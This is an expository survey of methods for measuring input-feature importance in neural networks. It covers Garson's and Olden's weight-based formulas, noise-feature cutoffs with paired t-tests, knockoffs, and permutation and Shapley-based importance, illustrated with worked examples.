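In 1991, G. D. Garson published a measure of feature importance based on a neural network's weights. In *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, Kingston, Maier and Lambert describe the calculation for a network with one output. For each path from a feature through a hidden node to the output, the analyst multiplies the two weights and takes the absolute value. At each hidden node, the analyst divides each feature's product by the total for all features to get the feature's share of that node. The analyst then adds up each feature's shares across the hidden nodes and scales the results to sum to 100%, which gives the importance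 of each feature.

This formula has a flaw that is easy to miss. All the products at a hidden node contain the same output weight, so it cancels in the division:

|wᵢⱼ vⱼ| / Σₘ |wₘⱼ vⱼ| = |wᵢⱼ| / Σₘ |wₘⱼ|

*Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* presents the simplified version of Garson's formula, in which the output weights no longer appear, so every hidden node counts equally again. In the example network, this version assigns 62% to the useful feature and 38% to the noise feature. The version in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* multiplies each share by the node's absolute output weight before adding up the shares, which gives 88% and 12%. Both versions carry Garson's name, so an analyst who reports "Garson importance" should say which formula produced it.

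Julian Olden's connection weights are simpler. The analyst multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the products with their signs:

connection weight of feature i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

In the example network, the scores are 16.2 and 2.0, which have the same ratio as the derivatives. A score's sign also shows whether the feature tends to raise or lower the output. Garson's method loses the sign because it uses absolute values. Kingston and colleagues object that it can also overstate a feature that raises the output through one hidden node and lowers it through another, because it adds the sizes of the two effects when they should offset each other.

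Chemists still use Garson's method. In *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, a network estimates the concentration of 2-nitrophenol from two electric currents, one for that compound and one for the similar 4-nitrophenol. Garson's method ranked the 2-nitrophenol current first. On paths through the first three hidden nodes, the product of the weights is always positive for the 2-nitrophenol current and always negative for the 4-nitrophenol current. Through these nodes, a rise in the 4-nitrophenol current therefore lowers the network's estimate, but Garson's percentages can't show the direction of an effect.

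### A simulation with known answers

Comparing these methods on real data is difficult because nobody knows the true importance of the variables. Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, made this objection to an earlier comparison of eight methods on an ecological data set. They instead generated random data from numeric relationships they had chosen, trained networks on it and compared each method's ranking of the predictors with the true ranking.

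Connection weights were the most accurate method, with an average similarity to the true ranking of 0.92, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. They were also the only method that consistently ranked every predictor correctly. The others identified the first few important predictors or none. Garson's algorithm was the least accurate, although it was the most common choice in ecology.

The result is strong evidence against Garson's algorithm, but connection weights have an advantage on some kinds of data. They leave out the biases and sigmoids, so they give the slope the network would have if every node were linear. For this reason, *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* treats them as the counterpart of regression coefficients. They should therefore do well when the outcome rises or falls steadily as each predictor increases.

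Kingston and colleagues tested weight-based saliency on a generated time series in which each value was 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus noise. They gave a network the last 15 values as inputs. They then shuffled the outcomes and retrained the network many times to see how large the connection weights would be by chance, and kept only inputs whose weights exceeded 95% of those from the shuffled data. The procedure found the right three inputs and removed all the hidden nodes, which a linear series doesn't need. With ordinary backpropagation, the remaining connection weights were 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57, close to the true coefficients.

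The method can miss a feature whose effect changes direction. For example, a feature x that runs from 0 to 1 might feed two hidden nodes, sigmoid(10x − 3) and sigmoid(10x − 7), with output weights of 1 and −1. The sum entering the output node rises from 0.05 at x = 0 to 0.76 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0.05 at x = 1. The feature matters, but its connection weight is 10 − 10 = 0 because the two hidden nodes differ only in their biases, which the formula omits. Garson's algorithm and Tarr's sum would both give this feature a score above zero.

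*How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (2015) finds that most systematic comparisons of methods for measuring input contributions share the same shortcomings. A fair test of connection weights would at least include relationships in which the output both rises and falls as an input increases.

### The same predictions from different weights

The more basic objection to all these scores is that an analyst can change the weights without changing the predictions. Zien, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure*, give the simplest case, in which the analyst multiplies a feature by a positive number and divides its weight by the same number. If *b* in the small model runs from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1, its weight has to be 10 instead of 1, which makes *b* 2.5 times as important as *a* by absolute weight.

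Tarr's own test shows that a feature's scale can affect training, so the saliency score depends on scale as well as information. Tarr gave a network for the exclusive-or problem four inputs: x, y, their product xy, and 2xy. The last two carry the same information, yet 2xy ranked first and xy second in all 20 runs. In the final run, xy scored about half as much as 2xy. Tarr had predicted this ranking because doubling a feature increases its variance, and considered the result a success.

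Derivatives have the same weakness, and normalising the features fixes it for both measures, as far as analysts can agree on a common scale. Normalising doesn't fix another problem that Zien and colleagues raise, which is that weights don't account for correlations between features. If the small model had two identical copies of *a*, each with a weight of 2, its predictions would be the same, but each copy's squared weight would be 4, for a total of 8 instead of 16.

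Normalisation also can't help when different weights inside the network produce the same function. Replacing the second hidden node in the example network with ten copies of itself, each with an output weight of 0.02 instead of 0.2, leaves every prediction the same because the copies together contribute exactly what the original did.

| Measure | Useful-to-noise ratio in the original network | Ratio with ten copies of the second node |
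|---|---|---|
| Derivative-based saliency | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| Sum of squared weights (Tarr) | 4.1 | 0.65 |
| Garson, output weights cancel | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| Garson, output weights kept | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Connection weights (Olden) | 8.1 | 8.1 |

Three of the measures now rank the noise feature above the useful one. This change does not affect measures that keep the output weights, although connection weights can fail in other ways, as the example with x shows.

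The same objection came up on a forum for users of the statistics software SAS, where the user rboire proposed scoring each variable by its share of the absolute input weights. One SAS employee advised against it because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model. Another suggested training a decision tree to reproduce the neural network's outputs and taking the variables' importance from the tree.

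Two of the networks that Kingston and colleagues trained on their time series had almost the same error. One had the correct three inputs, no hidden nodes and an error of 0.544. The other had all 15 inputs, two hidden nodes and an error of 0.542. Plots of their outputs almost coincided. In the larger network, the values from 12 and 13 steps back had connection weights of about 3.5 each, by far the largest, although neither belongs in the true formula. Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship and that this was not apparent from its error. But if the outputs were nearly the same, the weights may have overstated the effect of those two inputs. Derivatives at the data points would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the study did not calculate them.

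In practice, training is more likely to produce some equivalent sets of weights than others. Weights start small, and an analyst can avoid the worst distortions by normalising the features, using as few hidden nodes as possible and averaging over many networks. Under these conditions, Steppe considered weights suitable for "a cursory analysis" when a network has more than one hidden node. Weights also require little computation, which made them a natural basis for the signal-to-noise ratio that Air Force researchers later used for screening.

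### Weights in deep networks

In a network with many layers, the weights leaving the input nodes are only a small part of the calculation. Many deep networks also replace the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Multiplying the bias and all the weights into such a node by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten does not change the predictions. Tarr's scores therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale at every node in the first hidden layer, even if the features are normalised.

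Connection weights avoid this problem because the two factors cancel in the product. They also extend easily to more layers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) gives a rule that works backwards from the output, where R is the relevance of a node:

R of node i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × R of node j in the next layer

Applying this down to the inputs adds up the products along every path through the network. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes an older extension by Tamás Gedeon that considers only the weights from the inputs to the first two hidden layers, for simplicity and speed, but can still be slow for large networks.

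The main difficulty is that an inactive ReLU node outputs zero. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) gives this as the reason weight measures are unlikely to work well in deeper networks. The derivative for a case includes only the paths on which every node is active, whereas the connection weight includes all paths. The two agree if every node is active, but in a deep network different nodes are normally active for different cases.

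de Sá's *Variance-Based Feature Importance in Neural Networks* also uses Tarr's idea that the weights of useful features change during training. The method measures how much each input weight varies as the network learns and combines this variance with the weight's final value. The analyst therefore has to record the weights throughout training and can't apply the method to a finished model.

Researchers still use connection weights for an initial ranking of inputs when a deep network has many of them. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* applied them to a network that compresses measurements of gene activity and reconstructs blood pressure. Genes that earlier studies had linked to blood pressure scored relatively high, which supports the ranking with evidence from outside the network.

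## Saliency compared with a feature known to be noise

In the projectile problem, the projectile's striking mass has an average derivative-based saliency of 0.150. A column of random numbers in the same networks scored 0.151, so mass did no better than a feature that can't help predict anything. This is a much stronger reason to drop mass as an input than its low score compared with the angle of impact (0.960), because a weak feature can still be useful and a ranking has no natural cutoff.

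Irrelevant features don't score zero, so zero can't serve as the benchmark. The measures average absolute values or add up squares, so small random effects accumulate instead of cancelling. The network also fits some chance patterns in the noise feature. In the networks that Steppe trained, the average score of the noise feature was 0.141 for the exclusive-or problem, 0.151 for the projectiles and 0.093 for the infrared images. This score depends on the problem, the amount of training and the number of hidden nodes, so the analyst has to measure it in the same networks as the real features.

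### A cutoff from the noise feature

In *Multilayer Perceptrons for Classification*, Belue (1992) tried an early version of this idea on the projectile data. Networks that used only the inputs more salient than the noise trained faster and had a lower output error. In the same thesis, Belue tried to predict which Air Force pilots would leave the service, but no method could classify individual pilots accurately.

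In *Determining input features for multilayer perceptrons*, Belue and Bauer (1995) turned this into a general procedure. The analyst adds a noise feature, trains at least 30 networks with different starting weights and data splits, and averages each feature's saliency across the networks. They then calculate a one-sided confidence interval for the noise feature's average and keep only the features whose averages lie above it.

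Belue and Bauer's rule allows for uncertainty in the noise feature's average but not in the averages of the other features. This omission matters in the infrared results, where the reference noise feature averaged 0.0925 over 30 networks with a standard error of 0.0076, so a 95% interval would end at about 0.105. Steppe had added a second column of random numbers as a candidate feature, and the rule would have kept it because it averaged 0.115.

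### The paired test

Steppe and Bauer replaced the interval with a t-test on the difference between each feature and the noise. Their procedure has eight steps:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data.
2. Train a network with no surplus hidden nodes, and stop when the error on the training-test set is lowest.
3. Compute the saliency of every feature, including the noise.
4. Repeat the training and scoring at least ten times, with new starting weights and a new random split of the data.
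5. In each network, subtract the noise feature's saliency from that of each other feature.
6. For each feature, divide the average difference by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of networks. The result is t.
7. Keep the features whose t exceeds a cutoff.
8. Retrain the network on those features alone.

The subtraction takes place within each network because two scores from the same network are not independent. A network with steep outputs has larger derivatives for both useful features and noise, so subtracting one score from the other removes part of this shared variation.

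The cutoff must account for the number of features tested. If an analyst tests ten irrelevant features and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, the chance that at least one passes can be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the total risk among the tests. It works because the probability of at least one error is never larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, even when the tests depend on one another. They do here, since every feature is compared with the same noise column. Steppe allowed a risk of 0.005 per feature, which gives a cutoff of 2.756 for 30 networks. With the ten candidates in the infrared problem, the risk of any false pass is at most 5%.

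In the exclusive-or problem, the procedure clearly separated the two coordinates, x and y, from the noise. Their average saliencies were 2.06 and 2.15, compared with 0.14 for the reference noise, and their t-values were 31 and 44. The four other noise columns had average saliencies between 0.128 and 0.151, and none had a t-value above 0.6. Steppe had to train 38 networks to get 30 that met the required error rate.

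For the projectiles, the angle of impact, panel thickness and striking velocity all passed the test, with t-values between 14 and 20. The t-value was −0.05 for mass and −0.2 for the added noise column. Steppe retrained networks without mass and the noise column and found that the average error on the validation set varied less between runs. The average error rose sharply only when velocity was also removed.

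The infrared results are less clear-cut. All nine real features passed and the extra noise column failed:

| Infrared feature | Average saliency | t |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.537 | 25.2 |
| Complexity | 1.447 | 27.1 |
| Bright pixel ratio | 1.208 | 11.9 |
| Contrast ratio | 0.946 | 20.9 |
| Difference of means | 0.857 | 17.3 |
| Mean contrast | 0.853 | 15.6 |
| Length/width | 0.629 | 14.6 |
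| Compactness | 0.481 | 23.9 |
| Maximum brightness | 0.256 | 5.4 |
| Noise (candidate) | 0.115 | 1.6 |
| Noise (reference) | 0.093 | – |

Steppe removed features in order of saliency and retrained the classifier. Removing the first three, which were the noise candidate, maximum brightness and compactness, did not significantly change accuracy. Steppe therefore called the procedure conservative, meaning that it tends to keep features the classifier doesn't need. A feature can differ reliably from noise and still add nothing to what the other features provide.

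Steppe also used the t-values to sort the features, and put compactness in the "essential" group because its t-value was the third highest. This seems inconsistent with the removal results. Compactness has a high t-value because its score was nearly the same in every network, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The score of the bright pixel ratio was more than twice as large but had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so its t-value is half that of compactness. The t-value is useful for deciding whether a feature is more salient than the noise, but as a measure of importance it mixes the size of a feature's effect with how consistently training finds the same solution.

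### What more training runs can establish

The t-value also depends on how many networks the analyst trains. With ten infrared networks instead of 30, the t-value of maximum brightness fell from 5.37 to 3.02. This is close to the 3.10 we get by dividing 5.37 by the square root of three, as the formula requires if nothing about the feature changes. Steppe reported that the feature still passed at the 0.005 level. But the cutoff rises with fewer networks, and for ten it is 3.25, so maximum brightness should have failed.

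The opposite problem arises with many networks, because even a negligible difference can become significant. Suppose that a feature's saliency exceeds the noise by 0.01 on average, and that the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 between networks. That spread is realistic for the infrared data. The top feature there scores over 1.5, so an advantage of 0.01 is negligible. With 30 networks, the expected t-value is about 0.5. With about 670 networks, it reaches the cutoff. Training that many small networks took a lot of computing time in 1994 but takes very little now, so an analyst today could make almost any difference significant.

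A confidence interval for the difference avoids this problem. For maximum brightness, the 95% interval is about 0.10 to 0.23, compared with an average difference of 1.44 for the top feature. More networks would narrow the interval but not raise it.

The t-value and this interval are of little use for predicting what would happen with different data. In these experiments, Steppe trained all the networks for a problem on the same data set and varied only the starting weights and the order of the cases. The differences between the networks therefore come from variation in training, which the t-test treats as the only source of uncertainty. The procedure itself calls for a new split of the data each time, which helps a little, but the splits still draw on the same few hundred cases.

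A column of random numbers always has some accidental relationship with the outcome. With 350 training cases, its correlation with the class typically differs from zero by about 0.05, and with the 181 projectile firings, by about 0.07. This accidental relationship is the same for every network trained on those cases. Two noise columns can therefore have different average saliencies on a given data set, and enough retraining will make that difference statistically significant even though both columns are useless. The Bonferroni correction doesn't help, because it relies on the t-test's estimate of the false-positive risk, which is already too low.

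This may be what happened in the experiments of Sumrell, who applied the paired test to Fisher's data on three species of iris. The data contain four measurements of each flower, and Sumrell added a shuffled copy of each as a feature known to be irrelevant. Across 27 combinations of network size and training settings, with ten networks for each, the shuffled copy of sepal width repeatedly passed the test against the reference noise. Sumrell used the same shuffled column throughout, so retraining could not average out any chance relationship with the species. (The reference column also had a differently shaped distribution, which could have contributed.)

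Drawing a new noise column for each training run would average out the effect of chance patterns in any one column on the noise feature's score, but chance patterns in the candidate feature would still affect its score, because an analyst has only one set of measurements of a real feature. The analyst therefore needs to know how much the scores of useless features vary from one column, or one sample, to the next.

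### Screening in a single run

Before anyone in the Air Force group had addressed that problem, Sumrell looked for a way to reduce the computation. The new measure takes Tarr's weight-based saliency, divides it by the same sum for the noise feature and converts the ratio to decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio of feature i = 10 × log₁₀(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ² / Σⱼ wₙⱼ²)

Here wₙⱼ is the weight from the noise feature to hidden node j. A feature with the same sum of squared weights as the noise feature scores 0 decibels, one with ten times that sum scores 10, and one with half that sum scores about −3.

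Sumrell's screening removes features while the network trains. Once the ratios have settled, the analyst drops the feature with the lowest ratio and continues training with the rest, repeating this until no features are left. The analyst then finds the first removal that markedly raised the error rate on the test set, and keeps that feature and all those removed after it. Bauer, Stephen Alsing and Kelly Greene published a version of the method in 2000.

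The signal-to-noise ratio has the same denominator for every feature in a network, so it ranks them exactly as Tarr's measure does, and the noise feature does not affect the order in which features are removed. Like Tarr's measure, the ratio can change when the weights change, even if the predictions stay the same.

Dropping every feature below 0 decibels would still keep about half of the irrelevant ones if they are random noise with the same distribution as the reference, because each is equally likely to end up with larger or smaller weights than the reference. Sumrell's figures for one setting of the iris experiment show a similar rate. Over ten networks, the four shuffled columns scored above 0 in 16 of 40 cases, once reaching 9.1 decibels. In one network all four were positive, probably because the reference noise happened to end with unusually small weights. Petal length and petal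 width, the two most useful measurements, scored between 7.6 and 18.3 decibels.

Sumrell acknowledged that the method had no statistical validation and tested it by experiment instead. In 270 exclusive-or networks, both real inputs ranked above all the noise columns 93% of the time. All the failures occurred at a momentum rate of 0.9, which makes each weight update depend heavily on the previous one. At that rate and the lowest learning rate, both real inputs ranked above the noise in only 50 to 60% of the networks. The full screening kept the two real inputs at every setting tried.

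The iris screening was less stable. The error rate stayed low until the last feature was removed, so each run kept a single feature, which was petal length at one setting and petal width at two others. The two measurements are so highly correlated that either one is enough, but a single run doesn't show that the other would have done equally well. In another ten runs, the shuffled copy of sepal width was on average removed later than both real sepal measurements. This did no harm because the petal measurements stayed in even longer, but the order of removal didn't reliably rank the features in the middle. Sumrell recommended the method as a rough first pass to eliminate obvious noise before a more careful test with repeated training.

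### Tests that allow for the sample

Statisticians had instead studied irrelevant inputs by asking how a trained network would vary if the data were different. White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, treated the weights as statistical estimates, like regression coefficients. An irrelevant feature should have true weights of zero to every hidden node, so a test for irrelevance checks whether the estimated weights are further from zero than sampling error would explain.

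If the errors in the weights were uncorrelated, the test statistic would be

Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ / standard error of wᵢⱼ)²

A weight of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 contributes 16 to the sum, while the same weight with a standard error of 2 contributes 1. The full version also accounts for correlations between the errors. For an irrelevant feature and a large sample, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each hidden node. With four hidden nodes, it should exceed 14.86 in one sample out of 200. Tarr's measure adds up the same squared weights without adjusting for how precisely the data determine each one.

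The test performed badly when Steppe tried it on the 30 networks already trained for each of the three test problems, although in theory it needs only one network and deals with the right kind of uncertainty. In the exclusive-or problem, x passed in only 25 of the 30 networks and y in 22. In the projectile problem, the two noise columns passed in 6 and 11 networks, although the nominal error rate implies that each should rarely pass. In the infrared problem, complexity passed in 23 networks, and no other feature passed in more than 12. The standard deviation of the pixel values, which had the highest saliency, passed in seven.

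The theory requires conditions that these networks probably didn't meet. The sample has to be large, but the projectile networks had 35 weights and biases leading into the hidden layer alone, and only 181 firings to estimate them from. Training has to reach a true minimum of the error. The network also can't have redundant inputs or hidden nodes, because then different weights give the same predictions and there is no single true set of weights to estimate. An irrelevant input can itself create this redundancy. If a hidden node only fits noise, the data barely determine its weights.

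Later tests used resampling instead of a theoretical distribution. White and Racine (2001), in *Statistical Inference, the Bootstrap, and Neural-Network Modeling*, proposed tests of whether an individual input or a group of inputs is irrelevant, and applied them to exchange rates. They estimated the distribution of the test statistic with the bootstrap, which draws many artificial samples from the original data and recalculates the statistic on each. In a small simulation, the tests had reasonable error rates and a reasonable ability to detect relevant inputs.

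In *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, Horel and Giesecke (2019) based their test on the average squared derivative of the network's output over the cases in the data, rather than on resampling or the network's weights. Two networks with different weights and the same predictions have the same derivatives, so redundant weights don't affect the test. The hypothesis is that the derivative of the true relationship with respect to the feature is zero everywhere. In a linear model, this is the usual hypothesis that the feature's coefficient is zero.

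Steppe had rejected a test against zero because noise features always score above zero. Horel and Giesecke worked out how far above zero an irrelevant feature's score should be for a given amount of data. In large samples, an irrelevant feature's score, suitably scaled, follows a weighted mixture of chi-squared distributions. A feature is significant if its score would be implausibly high under this distribution. The analyst needs only one trained network and no noise column, and can then rank the significant features by score.

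The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid nodes, where the number of nodes grows with the sample size at a limited rate. It also assumes that training comes close to the best possible fit and that every combination of feature values within their ranges can occur. A yes-or-no feature violates the last assumption, as does a pair of features that determine each other.

The theory also becomes accurate only slowly as the sample grows. With many features, the score of an irrelevant one shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. In a linear regression, the squared coefficient of an irrelevant feature shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of cases, so the same reduction takes ten times as much data. The test is exact only for large samples, and the 181 projectile firings are far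 fewer than that.

*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) also starts from the derivatives but uses resampling to find out what scores occur by chance. Its first test checks whether a feature's derivative departs from zero. A second test checks whether the feature's effect is nonlinear by looking for variation in the derivative, which is the same at every case if the effect is a straight line.

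### More noise features, and better ones

With enough noise columns, an analyst can also test whether a feature's score could be due to chance. Suppose the analyst adds 19 columns of noise to the data and a candidate feature scores higher than all of them. If the candidate is irrelevant and interchangeable with the noise columns, each of the 20 is equally likely to score highest, so the chance of this result is 1 in 20. The calculation holds for a single trained network. It accounts for chance patterns in the data as well as the randomness of training, because each column has its own accidental relationship with the outcome.

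This requires a much larger network. The nine infrared features would become 28 inputs, and by Foley's rule the analyst would need at least 85 training cases in each class instead of 28. Hervé Stoppiglia and colleagues avoided this in 2003 with a method that calculates the effect of a random feature, or "probe", without adding thousands of columns. They ranked features one at a time by how much of the remaining variation in the outcome each one explained, and calculated the probability that a random probe would have ranked at least as high. The analyst chooses an acceptable risk of keeping a feature that is no better than a random one, and stops adding features when the probability exceeds it. The ranking comes from models that are linear in their coefficients, so a neural network may use the features differently.

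Boruta is a widely used method of this kind for random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. Miron Kursa and Witold Rudnicki published it in 2010. Boruta adds a shuffled copy of every feature, called a shadow feature, trains a forest and records which real features score higher than the best shadow. It repeats this with new shuffles, then accepts features that beat the best shadow in significantly more than half the rounds and rejects those that do so in significantly fewer than half.

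Shuffling gives each shadow the same distribution of values as a real feature, and scoring higher than the best of many shadows is harder than scoring higher than one noise column. But the rounds all use the same cases, so 100 rounds are not equivalent to 100 independent coin tosses. An irrelevant feature that happens to be related to the outcome in this sample will tend to score higher than the shadows in round after round. Boruta's significance level therefore controls only the errors from the shuffling and the forests' randomness. Like the t-test on retrained networks, it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many irrelevant features will pass.

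A more basic limitation of shuffled columns and random numbers is that they are unrelated to the other features. Suppose that the spread of an object's pixel values helps to identify tanks, and that its maximum brightness is correlated with the spread but adds no further information. A network that stops training early may rely on both. Maximum brightness then scores higher than a random column only because it is correlated with the spread.

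Rina Foygel Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced knockoffs for linear regression in 2015 to make this comparison fair, and Candès and colleagues extended them to other models in 2018. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, made without using the outcome, that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. More precisely, swapping any feature with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoff of maximum brightness would be as strongly correlated with the spread of pixel values as maximum brightness itself, so a model could use it equally well as a partial substitute for the spread. If the features are all independent, a fresh random draw from each feature's distribution is a valid knockoff, and the method resembles Belue and Bauer's with a separate noise column for each feature.

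The analyst trains one model on the features and knockoffs together and subtracts each knockoff's score from that of its original. Call the difference W. A relevant feature should have a large positive W. For a feature that adds nothing to the others, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are due to chance. The analyst chooses an acceptable share of false selections, q, and keeps the features with W ≥ T, where T is the smallest positive threshold for which

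(1 + number of features with W ≤ −T) / (number of features with W ≥ T) ≤ q

This knockoff procedure keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected, at or below q. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any saliency measure that treats a feature and its knockoff alike. It is looser than Steppe's Bonferroni correction, which aims to limit the chance of even one false selection, but more practical with thousands of features. An analyst who selects 50 genes at q = 0.1 accepts that about five of them may be irrelevant.

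Knockoffs would not have helped with the Air Force problems. Because of the 1 in the numerator, at q = 0.1 the method has to select at least ten features or none, and the infrared data have only nine. To construct the knockoffs, the analyst also has to know the joint distribution of the features or estimate it well. When one feature is almost a function of the others, its knockoff has to be nearly identical to it, so the two get similar scores and the method will probably miss the feature even if it matters.

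Yang Young Lu and colleagues adapted knockoffs to deep networks in 2018. Their network, DeepPINK, has an extra first layer in which each feature competes with its knockoff for a single connection to the rest of the network. They score both by multiplying the weights along the paths to the output, much as in Olden's connection weight method. Problems with this score can make the method miss relevant features, but they don't affect the false discovery rate, because they apply equally to a feature and its knockoff.

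Noise has a different role in recent work on choosing features during training. Pad, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *SAND*, put a layer in front of the network that mixes random noise into each feature:

new value of feature i = aᵢ × feature i + (1 − aᵢ) × noise

The network learns the gains aᵢ along with its weights, and the squares of the gains must add up to k, the number of features the analyst wants. With two features and k = 1, for example, the network can receive one feature intact and the other replaced by noise, or both partly mixed with noise, with gains of about 0.71. Training drives k of the gains towards 1 and the rest towards 0, which selects the features in one run without retraining. Pad and colleagues found that the method often matched or exceeded existing ones on standard data sets. But the analyst has to choose k beforehand, and the layer is designed to keep that many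 features even if fewer are relevant, so it doesn't provide the cutoff that Belue and Bauer wanted from their noise column.

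## Importance as the accuracy lost without a feature

A feature can change a network's outputs without making them more accurate, as compactness seems to have done in Steppe's infrared networks. Removal-based importance directly measures how much less accurate a model's predictions are without the feature.

A trained model can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to choose how to measure accuracy without a feature. The analyst can shuffle the feature's values and keep the same model, train a new model on the remaining features, or average the accuracy gained by adding the feature to every subset of the others.

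### Scrambling, leaving out and averaging over subsets

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works for any model. The analyst shuffles one feature's column, so that each case gets the value of some other case, and measures how much the error rises:

permutation importance of feature i = (1/P) Σₚ [ℓ(f(xₚ with feature i shuffled), yₚ) − ℓ(f(xₚ), yₚ)]

Here f is the trained model, yₚ is the right answer for case p, and ℓ is the loss, for example the squared error. If a feature is unrelated to both the outcome and the other features, shuffling it does not change the distribution of the data. Its expected importance on new cases is therefore zero, even if the network has fitted chance patterns in it. On the training cases, those fitted patterns would still make the score positive. Derivatives have no such zero point for unrelated features, which is why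 Belue and Bauer needed a noise column.

*LUCID* (2026) instead defines permutation importance as the average discrepancy between the original prediction and the prediction after scrambling the feature, without reference to the right answer. By that definition, a noise feature scores above zero whenever the network's output depends on it.

Leaving the feature out requires a second model, f₋ᵢ, trained on the remaining features:

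leave-out importance of feature i = (1/P) Σₚ [ℓ(f₋ᵢ(xₚ without feature i), yₚ) − ℓ(f(xₚ), yₚ)]

Both sums are over the test cases. Jing Lei and colleagues proposed this measure for general use in 2018 under the name LOCO ("leave one covariate out"). The score depends on how well the other features can replace the missing one, since the new model can use them differently. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) uses the name LOCO for a slightly different method, which shuffles the feature in the training data and refits the model.

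SAGE, which *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes, considers every subset of the features. Let v(S) be the reduction in average loss from knowing only the features in subset S, compared with always predicting the mean. The analyst estimates it by averaging the model's predictions over the values of the missing features. With d features,

SAGE value of feature i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

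The sum runs over all subsets that don't contain feature i. The weighted sum equals the average drop in loss when feature i is revealed, if the features are revealed one at a time in random order. The weights come from the Shapley value in game theory, which analysts also use to divide a single prediction among the features.

For the small model, output = sigmoid(4a + b − 2), suppose that *a* and *b* are independent and uniformly distributed, and that the outcome equals the output plus unpredictable noise. With squared error and a perfectly retrained model, the scores are:

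| Measure | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.109 | 0.0062 |
| Leave-out importance | 0.055 | 0.0031 |
| SAGE value | 0.054 | 0.0029 |

Permutation importance is exactly twice leave-out importance here. A model retrained without *a* predicts the average output over all values of *a*. When the values of *a* are shuffled instead, the original model's predictions vary with the wrong values, which adds the same amount of error again. Permutation importance therefore equals the total Sobol index times twice the output's variance, and the ratio between the features is about 18 to 1, as it was for the Sobol indices, rather than 4 to 1.

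Only the SAGE values have a meaningful sum, which according to *iSAGE* (2023) is the model's whole improvement in loss over predicting the mean, 0.057 here. The difference is clearer in the exclusive-or problem, where a perfect classifier reduces the squared error from 0.25 to zero. Retraining without x or without y brings the error back to 0.25, so the leave-out scores add up to twice the available improvement. SAGE gives each coordinate half of the improvement, 0.125.

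SAGE values are the best additive approximation to v(S), in a weighted least-squares sense, so they can't represent interactions. For example, x has a value of 0.125 even though v is zero for x alone, so the value could wrongly suggest that x is useful by itself. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns against using such scores as a rule for selecting features, and cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which the axioms behind Shapley values do not lead to a suitable subset.

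### Early shortcuts

In the late 1980s, researchers looked for ways to estimate the lost accuracy without removing anything. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, trained a network, scored the relevance of its input and hidden units, trimmed the least relevant and repeated the process. A unit's relevance is the error without it minus the error with it. To avoid calculating this separately for every unit, they attached a gate α to each one, which multiplies the unit's signal before it travels on. As Reed and Marks explain in *Neural Smithing* (1999), the unit behaves normally at α = 1 and has no influence at α = 0. The shortcut uses the slope of the error E at α = 1:

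relevance ≈ −∂E/∂α, evaluated at α = 1

A single backward pass gives this slope for every unit. But the approximation assumes that the error changes linearly as the gate closes. At *a* = *b* = 1, the small model's output is 0.95. If the right answer is 1, the absolute error is 0.05. Without *a*, the output would be 0.27 and the error 0.73, so the true relevance of *a* is 0.68. The slope gives only 0.18, because the sigmoid is nearly flat at 0.95 and much steeper on the way down to 0.27.

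For an input feature, the slope with respect to the gate equals the feature's value times the slope with respect to the feature. Steppe therefore described the measure as known-data saliency weighted by the feature's value. A case where the feature is zero contributes nothing, however steep the output is there.

Yann Le Cun and colleagues used second derivatives in a method called optimal brain damage. They approximated the change in error from deleting weights by a Taylor series, which estimates a function from its derivatives at one point, and made three simplifying assumptions. Training has reached a minimum of the error, so the first derivatives are zero. The effects of deleting different weights don't interact. Terms beyond the second derivative are negligible. For all the weights leaving feature i, this gives

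second-derivative saliency of feature i = ½ Σⱼ (∂²E/∂wᵢⱼ²) wᵢⱼ²

This is Tarr's sum of squared weights, with each squared weight multiplied by half the curvature of the error. The assumption that deletions don't interact is questionable for whole features. If a feature's effects through two hidden nodes cancel, deleting one weight would change the predictions but deleting both would not. The formula would still give the feature a high score because it adds the two separate effects. Cibas, Soulié and colleagues (1996), in *Variable selection with neural networks*, nevertheless developed a related method, optimal cell damage, for removing input variables.

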